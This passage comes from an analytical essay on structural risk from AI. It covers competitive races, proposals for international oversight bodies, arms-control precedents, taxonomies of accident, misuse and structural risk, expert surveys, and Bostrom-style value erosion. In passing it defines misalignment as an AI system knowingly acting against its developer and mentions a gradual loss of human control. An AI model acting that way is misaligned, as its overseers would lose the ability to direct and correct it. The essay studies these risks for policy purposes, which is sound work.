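Changing one actor's behavior may barely reduce a structural risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore argued that getting people to change their behavior together is often the most effective policy, and sometimes the only effective one.

Suppose ten companies sell similar AI systems. A company that skips its safety tests reaches customers sooner and takes $20 million of business from the others. Its product also causes more accidents, which damage trust in the whole industry and cost each of the ten companies $3 million. Skipping the tests leaves the company $17 million better off. But if all ten skip them, nobody gains any business and each company loses $30 million.

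An ethics code would not help much, because a company that followed it would give up $17 million and prevent only a tenth of the accidents. If the company fired the manager who skipped the tests, the next manager would face the same choice. Better engineers might make accidents rarer, but they would be under the same pressure to finish first. A $25 million fine for skipping the tests would work, because skipping them would then leave a company $8 million worse off. All ten companies would run the tests and avoid the $30 million loss. The fine is also a punishment, but it applies to every company and they all know about it in advance.

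Restraint by one actor can sometimes help. In 2022, Dafoe considered ways to make leaders more able to leave a race on their own, or less likely to underestimate its risks. A rival might respond by becoming more aggressive, but he thought the overall risk would usually still fall. This is more plausible in a race between two actors than in a race among many.

### Who should work on the problem, and when

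Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted social scientists and historians to join the engineers, biotechnology experts and ethicists who already worked on AI policy. Many social scientists and historians specialize in how outcomes that nobody wanted come about. Apart from some economists, few had paid much attention to AI, and they would need technical experts to help them understand what the systems could do. Zwetsloot and Dafoe were both political scientists, so they were recommending their own profession, but the advice follows from their argument, because knowing how a neural network fails does little to explain why two governments distrust each other.

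Zwetsloot and Dafoe also proposed spending more time on shared norms and institutions. These work only if people define the problem in roughly the same way, agree on where to draw lines, and have the technical means to detect violations and the political means to punish them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought this difficulty was a reason to start early, while things were relatively calm. Otherwise, governments might have to argue during a crisis about how to hold the discussion as well as what to do.

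These are modest proposals for more people and more thought, and they do not describe any particular institution. Dafoe had gone further in his agenda six months earlier.

### Why agreements between states are harder

Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can impose rules that companies accept, even if reluctantly. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the biggest domestic obstacle was usually that regulators lacked money and skill. Countries would also need a competent regulator for rules between them, but no higher authority exists to make those rules binding.

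In the agenda, Dafoe offered six conjectures about when states are more likely to cooperate on transformative AI, and judged how well AI fits each:

| Cooperation is more likely if the parties | Dafoe's judgment of AI in 2018 |
|---|---|
| see a strong shared interest in an agreement | Possibly favorable, if they come to see racing as an existential risk and cooperation as hugely beneficial |
| otherwise trust each other | Fairly favorable, since China and the West got along better than the rivals in other arms races |
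| agree on what compliance would mean | Unfavorable |
| can verify compliance easily, publicly and quickly | Unfavorable, though new technical methods might help |
| would risk little if another party cheated | Unfavorable, though new technical methods might help |
| have little else to gain by cheating | Unfavorable |

The risk from cheating depends partly on "breakout time", the time a state would need to get the forbidden technology once it started to cheat. If inspectors would notice cheating after three months, a breakout time of 24 months leaves the other states 21 months to respond, while a breakout time of four months leaves them only one. Faster progress in AI shortens breakout time, so an agreement that is safe when states sign it may later become unsafe.

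Verification is also difficult because inspectors may learn too much. A state that opens its data centers to prove it is not building a weapon might reveal how to attack them. Dafoe described this in 2022 as a trade-off between transparency and security, and called it a core obstacle to agreements on mutual restraint.

Dafoe also summarized work with Waqar Zaidi on why military AI would probably be harder to control than nuclear weapons. AI is worth far more to the civilian economy, more countries and companies have it, and its dangers are harder to understand. Computer chips are among the easier components to track, but the same chips have peaceful and military uses. Extra nuclear weapons add little once a state can reliably retaliate, whereas each advance in AI might bring a further advantage. His nuclear example was China, which had kept fewer than 300 warheads for nearly six decades.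 China has since built many more, so even nuclear rivalry may not level off as reliably as he suggested.

### Four kinds of international body

Dafoe described four models for a third-party organization that might help states avoid or end a race. They differ in how much power the organization would have. Suppose a laboratory trains an AI system that is more dangerous than the rules allow:

- A **standards agency** would have written the rule, so everyone would know that the laboratory had broken it. The agency could do nothing else.
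- An agency like the **World Trade Organization (WTO) or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)** would also investigate and rule on the violation. It could then authorize other states to impose sanctions.
- An **enforcement agency** would have enough power of its own to make the laboratory stop.
- An **AI development authority** would prevent the violation by controlling the dangerous technology itself. It would have a monopoly on developing such systems, outside the control of the great powers.

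Dafoe thought the standards agency was feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing. It would meet his condition that the parties agree on what compliance means, and the other bodies would have nothing to enforce without it.

An agency that relies on states to impose sanctions can do little if a powerful state refuses to cooperate. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto a response. The WTO's appeals body stopped working in December 2019 after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

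The development authority has a failed precedent. In 1946, the United States proposed an Atomic Development Authority, which would have controlled uranium and the most dangerous nuclear plants worldwide. Under the version that Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations, the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were in place, and no country could have vetoed punishment for violations. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs first and did not want foreign inspectors on its territory. A country that leads in AI would also have to decide whether to give up its advantage before or after its rivals accept controls.

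### The ozone layer and missile defenses

Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Montreal Protocol and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty as evidence that nations can sometimes hold off the destabilizing effects of a technology. They do not explain why either agreement worked, and the two worked for different reasons.

Countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to reduce their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Two years earlier, scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and some of them expected to profit from substitutes. Members agreed to stop buying CFCs from countries that stayed out, so staying out became more expensive with each new member. Poorer countries received extra time to comply and, later, funding. Every member of the United Nations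 eventually joined.

Countries had much stronger incentives to cooperate on the Montreal Protocol than they do in an AI race. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States far more than it cost, even if no other country did the same. Giving up CFCs also did not weaken a country militarily. The protocol is therefore good evidence that trade rules can bring reluctant countries into an agreement, but weak evidence that military rivals will give up something that makes them stronger.

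The ABM Treaty is a closer comparison. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defenses against long-range missiles to two sites each, which they later reduced to one. Such defenses can weaken deterrence by threatening the rival's ability to retaliate. They were also expensive, and the rival could overwhelm them by building more missiles. Both governments therefore had a strong interest in limits.

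The United States and the Soviet Union did not need to trust each other much to sign the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, because a nationwide missile defense would require large radars that took years to build and were visible to satellites. In 1983, the United States spotted a radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that broke the treaty. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. This suggests that good verification and a long breakout time can make up for a lack of trust. Large data centers are also visible to satellites, but satellite images don't show what the computers inside are doing.

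The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years. Either side could leave with six months' notice, and President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, arguing that the United States needed defenses against terrorists and hostile smaller states. The day after the treaty ended in June 2002, Russia declared it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. The ABM Treaty had worked while both governments wanted it, but no outside body could hold the United States to it once the U.S. government decided to leave.

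### A body strong enough to end a race

An organization that could force the United States or China to stop would also be very dangerous in the wrong hands, a problem Dafoe raised in the agenda. He thought preventing new extreme risks might require central control over AI development, or extensive surveillance of AI projects and the ability to shut them down. He also thought several cooperating powers might be able to keep the world safe, and asked which arrangement would infringe least on people's freedom.

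In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, first drafted in 2016, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) write that superintelligent AI might lead to the discovery of a weapon that is cheap and easy to build and could destroy humanity. In that case, an agreement among nearly everyone would not be enough. They therefore want drastic measures to be available if nothing else would prevent a catastrophe, a principle they call "conditional stabilization". These measures might include intensive global surveillance, strict suppression of dangerous knowledge or a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

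They also worry about concentrated power and argue for spreading it widely, because most people would rather be certain of controlling their own lives than have a 10 percent chance of controlling ten people's lives. They do not explain how power could be spread widely under a singleton, and they acknowledge that concrete policies would need further work.

Dafoe lists safeguards against tyranny, including elections, independent courts, protected rights and federalism. These have worked in many countries, but they would be under more strain in a world authority with automated enforcement. Its leaders would rely on fewer people who could refuse an order, and its victims would have no other country to flee to. An agency that only publishes standards poses almost none of this danger, but it can't stop a determined government either.

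### The proposals of late 2026

In September 2026, a month after OpenAI announced its first pause, UN Secretary-General António Guterres made an argument close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he warned against a race to the bottom on safety and said isolated and unverifiable voluntary pauses would not solve the problem.

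On November 23, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked UN members to develop a global framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted it within a year, with credible and independent oversight. The framework would include common safety measures, approaches to testing and transparency requirements, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). His proposal is mostly Dafoe's standards agency, with some of the checking an IAEA would do and no mention of sanctions. Guterres was due to leave office at the end of December, so someone else would have to complete the work.

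Governments and companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security two weeks earlier. The Dutch government published the text as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which states that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone. The signers promised to develop a common framework for evaluating advanced models and to share warnings about serious incidents. Developers also promised to build ways of shutting down their models. The text emphasizes misuse and loss of control over AI systems, so the signers proposed a collective remedy mainly for the two older kinds of risk.

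Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported the next day that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions. She also noted that the signers had not agreed on any shared limits on risk. The number of governments grew from six in her report to 18 by the Barbados summit, according to French President Emmanuel Macron.

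Of Dafoe's six conditions, shared interest in an agreement has probably improved the most since 2018. Guterres called runaway AI an existential threat, and some of the people building AI want to slow down. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that these include executives linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to go ahead at full speed. In September, technology executives signed an agreement with President Donald Trump focused mainly on self-regulation. Under self-regulation, a company that keeps its promises can still lose business to one that doesn't.

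Trust has declined. By 2022, Dafoe was describing a separation of Chinese and Western technology, including American efforts to keep advanced chipmaking equipment out of China. There is still no agreement on what compliance would mean, since Guterres was asking for common baselines and the Paris signers had only promised to work on a framework. Independent testers can examine a model that its developer gives them, but this does not show whether a rival is secretly training another. The faster AI improves, the more a state could lose by waiting while another cheats.

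Macron suggested making access to markets conditional on accepting the principles of the Paris Call. This resembles the trade rules of the Montreal Protocol and would put pressure on Google and Meta, which earn a lot of money abroad. It would put much less pressure on an army, which has no foreign customers.

The US Congress could deal with competition among American companies without waiting for other countries. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so no American company could get ahead of another by skipping the review.

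A draft called the SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the race itself, because it would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The limits would also apply to only one side of an international race, so how long Congress kept them might depend on what China did.

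## Whether structural risk is a separate category

A legislature can regulate a race between AI companies without deciding whether structural risk is a separate kind of risk. The question matters more to people who assign money and responsibility by kind of risk, because they need to know what each kind includes.

### A perspective on any risk

In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), Sam Clarke, a researcher at GovAI, and Jess Whittlestone argued that structure is first of all a perspective, which involves asking how incentives make people more likely to do harm, even if they are competent and mean well. One can ask this about almost any accident or act of misuse. Clarke and Whittlestone therefore thought it made no sense to ask what share of existential risk from AI (the risk that it destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects) is structural, or how much to spend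 on reducing "structural risk".

Risk can't be divided into accidental and structural shares, because the same risk can be both. For example, a company might skip a safety test because a rival is about to release a similar product, and a fault that the test would have found might then cause a disaster. A better engineer could have prevented the disaster by avoiding the fault, and slowing the race could have prevented it by giving the company time for the test. The whole risk therefore counts as both accidental and structural, and the shares add up to 200 percent.

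Clarke and Whittlestone suggest asking instead how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk, compared with other remedies. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 10 percent, and better engineering would lower it to 6 percent while a rule that slowed the race would lower it to 5 percent. The rule would reduce the risk slightly more, whether or not the risk is classified as structural.

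They also describe two groups of risks that this perspective helps to explain, matching the two directions of causation in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article. The first group is AI risks with structural causes. For example, researchers gain reputation by publishing, so they may release a language model that someone else uses to mass-produce misinformation. The second group is "non-AI" risks that AI helps to cause. If AI speeds up biotechnology, an attacker might exploit the advances without using an AI system.

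Both groups overlap with accidents and misuse. The misinformation is misuse as well as structural, and the Uber crash was partly an accident. But some of their examples require neither malice nor incompetence. AI can create monopolies by making large companies more efficient, and better tracking can upset the nuclear balance. These cases have no culprit to stop or faulty machine to repair, which seems enough to justify a separate category, though a small one with vague boundaries. Clarke and Whittlestone allow that it could be defined as the risks in which structural causes matter most.

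Clarke later became more doubtful, writing in the comments under the post that the terminology mostly adds a confusing abstraction. In Clarke's view, things go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, and often because of all three. One could name each risk after its main cause, but it is unclear what "main" would mean. Clarke's simpler version still covers the idea of structural risk without using the word "structural", because incentives are one of the three causes.

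### What "accident" leaves out

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger (2023) was more concerned about problems with the two older categories. He argued that calling a disaster an accident excuses developers who should have seen it coming, while calling it misuse implies that they wanted it, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He expected disaster to come from somewhat selfish people who will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit.

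Krueger also wrote that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. Clarke and Whittlestone had rejected this kind of claim, yet Krueger recommended their post as a primer in the next line. His claim makes more sense if it means that incentives play a large part in most of the likely routes to disaster.

Several people replied that "accident" does not excuse anyone. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, noted that President Carter's commission on the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had "accident" in its name and still assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah gave the example of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which people call accidents while blaming Boeing. To Shah, "structural" sounded more like an excuse, because it suggests that the fault lay in the situation rather than with any particular person or organization.

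Krueger called this a good point. But he feared that people who heard "accident" would ask only for more careful developers and overlook the incentives that push developers to be less careful.

Shah's worry seems justified, since a company that blames the race for an early release still chose the release date. But one can blame a company and change its incentives at the same time, for example by fining it for skipping safety tests.

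Byrnes also wanted to keep the distinction between accident and misuse because newcomers who hear that AI could kill everyone tend to assume that somebody would be using it to do so. He found that they kept assuming this however often he corrected them, so they need some way to distinguish a catastrophe intended by the people who switched on the AI from an unintended one. Krueger accepted that the contrast had probably been a useful simplification in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. He later clarified that he objected mainly to treating accident and misuse as the only two possibilities.

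Byrnes came to agree with him on that point. He imagined a war in which the generals on each side tell their AI to win, even if civilians die. Both AIs do what the generals want, and together they kill everyone. Neither AI has malfunctioned, and Byrnes would not necessarily call either side's conduct misuse.

### Five degrees of blame

Lawyers have more than two words for this. A commenter on Clarke and Whittlestone's post listed five degrees of responsibility, and Krueger included a slide on legal notions of culpability in his own. Suppose a company sells an AI system that sets drug doses in hospitals, and the system gives a patient a fatal dose. The company's responsibility depends on what it wanted and knew:

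| Degree | What happened at the company |
|---|---|
| Intent | It set the system to kill the patient. |
| Oblique intent | It knew that some patients would die, did not want them to, and sold the system anyway. |
| Recklessness | Its testers warned that a fatal dose was possible, and managers went ahead. |
| Negligence | It skipped a test that any competent developer would have run. |
| Accident | It took every reasonable precaution, and nobody could have expected the fault. |

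Only intentional harm is clearly misuse. If "accident" covers all unintended harm, it includes every other case in the table, from a company that ignored its own testers to one that did nothing wrong. Krueger expects most of the danger to come from the cases in the middle of the table.

More precise words can have drawbacks too. Rob Bensinger, another commenter under Krueger's post, thought that researchers who heard about "recklessness risk" might not feel reckless at work and so conclude that the warning was for someone else.

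The legal scale also applies to only one company's conduct and does not explain why the managers ignored the testers. If a rival was due to sell a similar system the next month, the managers of every company in the market may have had the same reason to go ahead, and convicting one of them might not make the next hospital much safer. Byrnes's war also fits poorly on the scale, since each general may have acted as a court would expect. Incentives are a separate question from blame, so a finer scale of blame does not replace the structural perspective.

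### An attempt to classify structural risks

Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, tries to make the idea more systematic. He starts from Clarke's two groups and adds a third for feedback loops:

- **Structural causes that come before the AI hazard.** Software developers have a strong custom of sharing their work openly. A government might put a freely available model into its defense systems without knowing about a critical fault.
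- **AI systems that come before the wider harm.** Programs that choose what people see on social media may make their views more extreme, which leaves voters with fewer facts in common.
- **Feedback loops.** China's policy of removing barriers between civilian and military research increased American distrust, and the United States restricted sales of advanced chips. In Kilian's account, the restrictions created a black market and sped up China's own chipmaking.

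Kilian admits that it is hard to decide what came first. American distrust of China is older than the policy on research, and the policy was partly a response to American power.

He then identifies three forces behind structural risks: trust, power and incentives. Each can operate among individuals and companies, among states, or across the world. In one of his examples, a state doubts that its rival will show restraint, so it puts untested AI into its strategic weapons before the rival can do the same. Classifying risks this way is meant to show where a policy would do the most good. A treaty might help with distrust between states, while a regulator might do more about a company's incentives.

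The three forces are hard to separate, however. Kilian lists under trust the example of a company that ignores safety standards because of market pressure, though incentives would fit at least as well. He also counts the use of AI to design a bioweapon as a structural risk. The person who makes the weapon is misusing AI, but the risk is also structural because AI lets many more people make one. The same is true of almost any dangerous ability that becomes easier to acquire, so a category this broad excludes very little.

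Kilian concedes that structural risks are difficult to separate and that it may be clearer to treat structure as a perspective. But he also argues that the interaction of technology and society is a more pressing danger to international security than accidents or malicious people, and that comparison requires structural risk to be a separate category.

### Google DeepMind's fourth area

Two years after his exchange with Krueger, Shah returned to the subject as first author of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for making AGI safe. Dafoe, by then at the company, was a co-author. The paper distinguishes four areas of risk. It keeps misuse, splits accidents into misalignment (an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's wishes) and mistakes (the system does not know that it is causing harm), and adds structural risk as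 the fourth.

Their definition extends Zwetsloot and Dafoe's one-agent test to machines. A harm is structural if it arises among several people, organizations or AI systems, and if changing one person's behavior, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it. They say the four areas overlap and are not a categorization. They chose these areas because each calls for different remedies.

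Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their strategy. They explain that this area is much bigger than the others, that each risk in it often needs its own approach, and that many of the remedies are new norms or institutions, which an AI developer can't easily create. They expect better alignment methods to help indirectly, since a government can require more of AI systems if developers know how to make the systems comply. They also call for wider agreement on standards, to prevent a race to the bottom on safety. Excluding structural risks is reasonable for an engineering plan, but they leave the rest of the work to the future without suggesting who should do it.

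The examples include AI companions that distract people from real relationships, work that no longer gives people a sense of achievement, AI systems that might be conscious, more stable dictatorships and a gradual loss of human control. Competition could worsen several of these, but it isn't what they have in common. They seem to be grouped together mainly because they did not fit under the other three headings.

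Shah and colleagues also say that structural risks develop slowly enough to leave, in principle, plenty of time to counteract them. A flash war would leave no time once it began, but one could still call it structural by counting from when the armies adopted the weapons, years earlier.

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, uses the same four areas in a study at the UK AI Security Institute, but includes structural harms that happen much faster. If many people gave AI agents control of their bank accounts, for example, the agents might all withdraw money at once and cause a bank run. Stein considers the structural risks of agents mostly theoretical so far.

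The conditions for them are becoming more common, though. Stein examined 177,436 tools, the programs through which agents read data or act on other systems. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of tool use involving tools that let agents change something, such as a file or an account, rose from 27 to 65 percent. A regulator could use a figure like this to see that many agents have gained the power to act, before their actions interact badly.

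### Three meanings of "systemic risk"

Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Dafoe emphasised competition when he used the term "systemic risks" in 2018, but they use it for risks that result from the widespread use of highly capable AI across society and the economy.

The report covers only two systemic risks, disruption of the labor market and harm to human autonomy. It defines autonomy as a person's ability to make informed choices and act on them. Its evidence is about individuals, such as people who think less critically because they rely on AI or who trust AI answers without checking. This concern is much narrower than a whole society losing influence over its future. Competitive pressure to put speed ahead of safety, the mechanism that most concerned Dafoe, appears outside the discussion of systemic risks,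 as an obstacle to managing risks.

The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in yet another way, as Bengio and colleagues point out, to refer to large-scale harm from general-purpose AI models. The version that became law in 2024 presumed that a model was capable enough to pose systemic risk if its training had taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A regulator can therefore classify a single model as posing systemic risk, even if the company that made it has no rivals.

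The use of a powerful model by a terrorist to help create a dangerous virus is a systemic risk under the EU's law, but Bengio and colleagues would classify it as malicious use, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe as misuse. A law against "systemic risk" may therefore do a great deal to address terrorism while doing very little about races to develop AI.

### What an auditor can check

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts examine the safety and security of leading AI companies, with access to confidential information. They exclude structural risks and limit the audits to harms that an auditor can link directly to something a company did or failed to do. The 2018 report on malicious use, which Miles Brundage also co-wrote, left out structural risks too.

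Their list has four parts: misuse, unintended behavior, information security and "emergent social phenomena", such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They did not design it to cover structural risks such as the gradual loss of skills, the transformation of the economy, or a society that can no longer cope with a power cut because it relies on AI. They do not oppose auditing companies for these risks, and think companies might have to disclose information that would help others deal with them.

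The boundary is unsettled. For example, an auditor using this list would examine emotional dependence, while Shah and colleagues classify a similar harm from AI companions as structural and leave it out of their strategy.

Brundage and colleagues compared their list with the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm from AI. The list covered all of them except those that did not involve the most capable general-purpose systems or did not cause very serious harm. This is good evidence that the list covers incidents but weak evidence that structural risks are rare, because people report an incident when they can point to a particular system and a particular harm. When a profession slowly forgets how to do its work, they can't point to either.

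The proposed audits could still catch some effects of competition. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine how a company decides to develop and release its systems, so an auditor might find that managers had ignored a warning in order to launch first. But an auditor who examines one company cannot slow down its rivals.

### What 272 experts feared most

Saeri and colleagues surveyed experts using a list of 24 risks that had no "structural" heading. The list put competition, concentrated power and unemployment under socioeconomic and environmental harm, loss of human agency under human–computer interaction, and harm from many interacting AI systems under technical safety. The experts could therefore judge each of these risks without agreeing on whether they formed a single category.

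"Competitive dynamics", meaning a race that makes developers or states more likely to release unsafe systems, tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 on a scale of 1 to 5. "Power centralization" was just below it at 3.47. If companies and governments took no new measures, the experts estimated on average that competitive dynamics had about a 17 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 and power centralization had an 18 percent chance.

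The experts' estimates for competitive dynamics and power centralization differed more when they assumed that companies and governments would make practical, affordable efforts to reduce the risks. The estimate fell to 7 percent for competitive dynamics but only to 11 percent for power centralization. The experts may think that races are easier to restrain than powerful companies and governments, but Saeri and colleagues say their study's design can't establish this. The experts rated only risks they knew about, and people who study races may worry about them more than others do.

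When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the whole list, 23.5 percent included power centralization. Only weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8 percent, ranked higher. Competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices, despite its high severity.

Loss of human agency was not among the top five on either measure. The experts still gave it a 5 to 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm if practical efforts were made to reduce it. These results are little evidence about whether humanity might collectively lose control over events, because the definition combined that possibility with much more personal harms, such as feelings of powerlessness or declining mental abilities. The survey also covered only the next five years, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find gradual social changes harder to picture as catastrophic than attacks.

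Adding the figures would not give a total for structural risk, because the same disaster could count twice. For example, a race that leads to the release of a misaligned system could count under both competitive dynamics and misalignment. The experts were in effect rating causes and outcomes on the same list, a problem Clarke and Whittlestone had warned about.

### Attention without an owner

The idea of structural risk has directed some attention to such harms. In 2025, Google DeepMind named structural risk as one of four areas of risk but left it out of its strategy, and the proposed auditors would mostly leave it alone too. Both had the sensible reason that a single company can't do much about it. That follows almost directly from the definition, because a harm that one company could prevent would not pass the one-agent test. If every organization uses this reason, structural risk becomes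 a category for the risks that none of them address.

Narrower names than "structural risk" seem to work better. Experts could estimate the danger from competition or concentrated power, and a government could make a competition authority responsible for concentrated power and a labor ministry responsible for the effects of automation. It would be much harder to put anyone in charge of "structure". These bodies would still benefit from looking for structural causes of the risks they already handle, especially when the same kind of accident keeps happening at different companies.

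Naming the parties responsible for a risk may not be enough to ensure that they manage it. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues assigned the most responsibility for nearly every risk to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues warn of an "accountability sink", in which so many actors share a responsibility that none of them takes it. They also warn that the two main groups could fail together. Competition gives developers a reason to press for weaker rules, and a government that gives in can no longer make up for developers' lack of care.

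## Value erosion from competition among controllable systems

Value erosion may be the hardest of Dafoe's four catastrophic risks to make anyone responsible for. It could happen even if every AI system did what its operator intended and humanity avoided tyranny and war. Dafoe describes it in a single sentence of the agenda and thanks Dewey for suggesting such a clear statement. In his description, each actor "repeatedly confronts a steep trade-off" between pursuing its final values, the things it values for their own sake, and adapting to the competition to gain power and wealth.

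Suppose the owners of a newspaper care about careful reporting, but a rival has handed most of its work to software and charges less. To keep up, the owners cut back on checking each year. If each cut removes 5 percent of the remaining quality, 95 percent of the original quality is left after one year and 36 percent after twenty. None of the cuts looks like a disaster, and the owners prefer each one to bankruptcy.

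The owners may plan to restore the old standards once they are safely ahead. Power and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so it can make sense to gain them first and pursue one's values afterward. But if the competition never ends, the owners may never feel safe enough to restore those standards.

When Dafoe returned to the subject after 2018, he pointed to a 2004 paper by Bostrom. The idea also resembles Dafoe's academic work on the history of technology, which he began before he worked on AI.

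### Bostrom's two futures

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argues that evolution will not necessarily keep producing better forms of life just because it has done so until now. He imagines a future with "uploads", human minds that run on computers and can copy themselves almost instantly.

In his first scenario, uploads save effort by renting skills. An upload that needs to do its accounts buys time on an arithmetic module. Later it rents another module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually an "executive" module that scans its goals and manages its life to fulfill them. Some uploads prefer to think for themselves, but they are less efficient, so the others outcompete them. The result might be a rich and complicated economy with no conscious beings in it to benefit from the wealth.

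The executive module is a controllable system because it pursues exactly what its customer wants. The customer disappears as a result of a long series of sensible purchases.

In the second scenario, the workers remain conscious but do only dull, intense work. Play, art, friendship and humor helped our ancestors survive and have children. Bostrom sees no guarantee that these traits and activities will help anyone compete in a very different economy.

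His argument depends on four premises:

- Some agents will give up leisure, or even consciousness, to gain an advantage. Bostrom thinks we can safely assume this, because some people alive today would do it.
- The sacrifice makes them more productive. This is uncertain, since modules might work well only if they fit one another so closely that whole, human-like minds remain the most efficient. Bostrom sees no strong reason to count on that.
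- More productive agents multiply, or gain resources, faster than others.
- Nobody changes the rules to favor agents with more worthwhile lives.

Bostrom says we have no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that evolution will lead to either future by default. He mainly wants to weaken people's confidence that progress will continue on its own.

Bostrom also considers the hope that future minds might keep art alive for the same reason animals and people put great effort into songs, dances and ornaments, which are hard to fake and so advertise health, skill or wealth. He doubts it, partly because uploads would not need to attract mates and an auditor could inspect a mind's abilities directly. Some displays are also worthless in themselves, as when rival chiefs in the potlatch ceremonies of the American Northwest publicly destroyed large amounts of their own wealth.

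### Horses, owners and copies

Bostrom returned to both scenarios ten years later in *Superintelligence*, in a chapter on "multipolar" outcomes. In these outcomes, no single power controls the world after machines reach human level. The chapter begins with the economics of work and compares human workers to horses. Horses became more useful as people built more carriages and plows, until cars and tractors replaced them. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and about 2 million by the early 1950s. Human labor could lose its value in the same way if machines did people's jobs for less than it costs a person to live.

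Unlike horses, people own capital. If machines made the economy many times larger, even someone with a small share of it could live well without working. This depends on the law continuing to protect owners who no longer work.

It also depends on population. Bostrom explains in the 2004 paper that average income has risen because the economy has grown faster than the number of people. Most people want few children, and children take years to grow up. Neither limit applies to minds that can copy themselves. If an economy doubled every year and a population of uploads doubled every week, then after ten weeks there would be 1,024 times as many uploads sharing an economy only 14 percent larger, and average income would have fallen by 99.9 percent. In practice, the copying would stop earlier, when most uploads could no longer afford the computers they run on.

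The wage argument is the most relevant to near-future AI because it requires only cheap, obedient machines. The population argument requires minds that want to copy themselves and a society that lets them.

### How competition limits choice

Dafoe reached a similar idea through a debate among historians about whether people control technological change. Historians who study a single invention closely usually find people making choices, while those who study several centuries find trends that nobody seems able to stop. Some of the first group conclude that technology never forces anyone to do anything. In a 2015 article on technological determinism, Dafoe suggested that both groups could be right at the scale they study, and that military and economic competition explains the long trends.

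He described the mechanism in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. A community can ignore a new technology for a while, but if another community uses it to become richer or stronger, the first must eventually adopt it or lose resources to its rival. He answered the saying that technology merely opens a door by arguing that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through."

This argument also assumes that every way of life needs resources to survive, that some uses of technology bring in more resources than others, and that competition reaches everyone sooner or later. Dafoe's best example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who preserved a society ruled by samurai for more than two centuries. By his account, they brought the country's gunmakers together and paid them not to make guns until the skill was lost. This overstates the change, since Japanese gunsmiths kept making matchlocks,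 but Japan did fall far behind the West militarily. In 1853, Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships, demanded trade, and demonstrated his cannons. Within about 15 years the shogunate had fallen, and Japan's new leaders were rushing to study Western industry.

Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, pointed out that the sea had protected Japan, and that a country on the Asian steppe would have had much less freedom to fall behind. Values that reduce a society's strength can therefore last a long time if its rivals are far away. Competition can also remove things few people would now defend, as it did with the privileges of the samurai.

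Wiblin doubted that the same pressure shapes a country like modern Britain, which has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbors. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a lot, but he thought that warnings about falling behind an adversary could still push a country into reform. The political scientists Milner and Solstad make a related argument about states in general. In *Technological Change and the International System*, they argue that competition makes leaders more willing to speed up the adoption of technology because they fear attack or coercion. This supports Dafoe's premise about competition but does not establish the other part of value erosion, that adopting a technology requires a country to give up something it values.

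### Two economies over fifty years

An invented example shows how a society could lose influence without a war or a disobedient machine. Two economies start at the same size, and both use AI systems that do what their operators intend. The human-run economy keeps people in every major decision and grows by 5 percent a year. The automated economy leaves those decisions to its machines and grows by 10 percent. After *t* years, the human-run economy's share of their joint output is

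1.05ᵗ / (1.05ᵗ + 1.10ᵗ).

| Years | Human-run economy (start = 1) | Automated economy (start = 1) | Human-run share of joint output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 39% |
| 25 | 3.4 | 10.8 | 24% |
| 50 | 11.5 | 117.4 | 9% |
| 100 | 131.5 | 13,781 | 1% |

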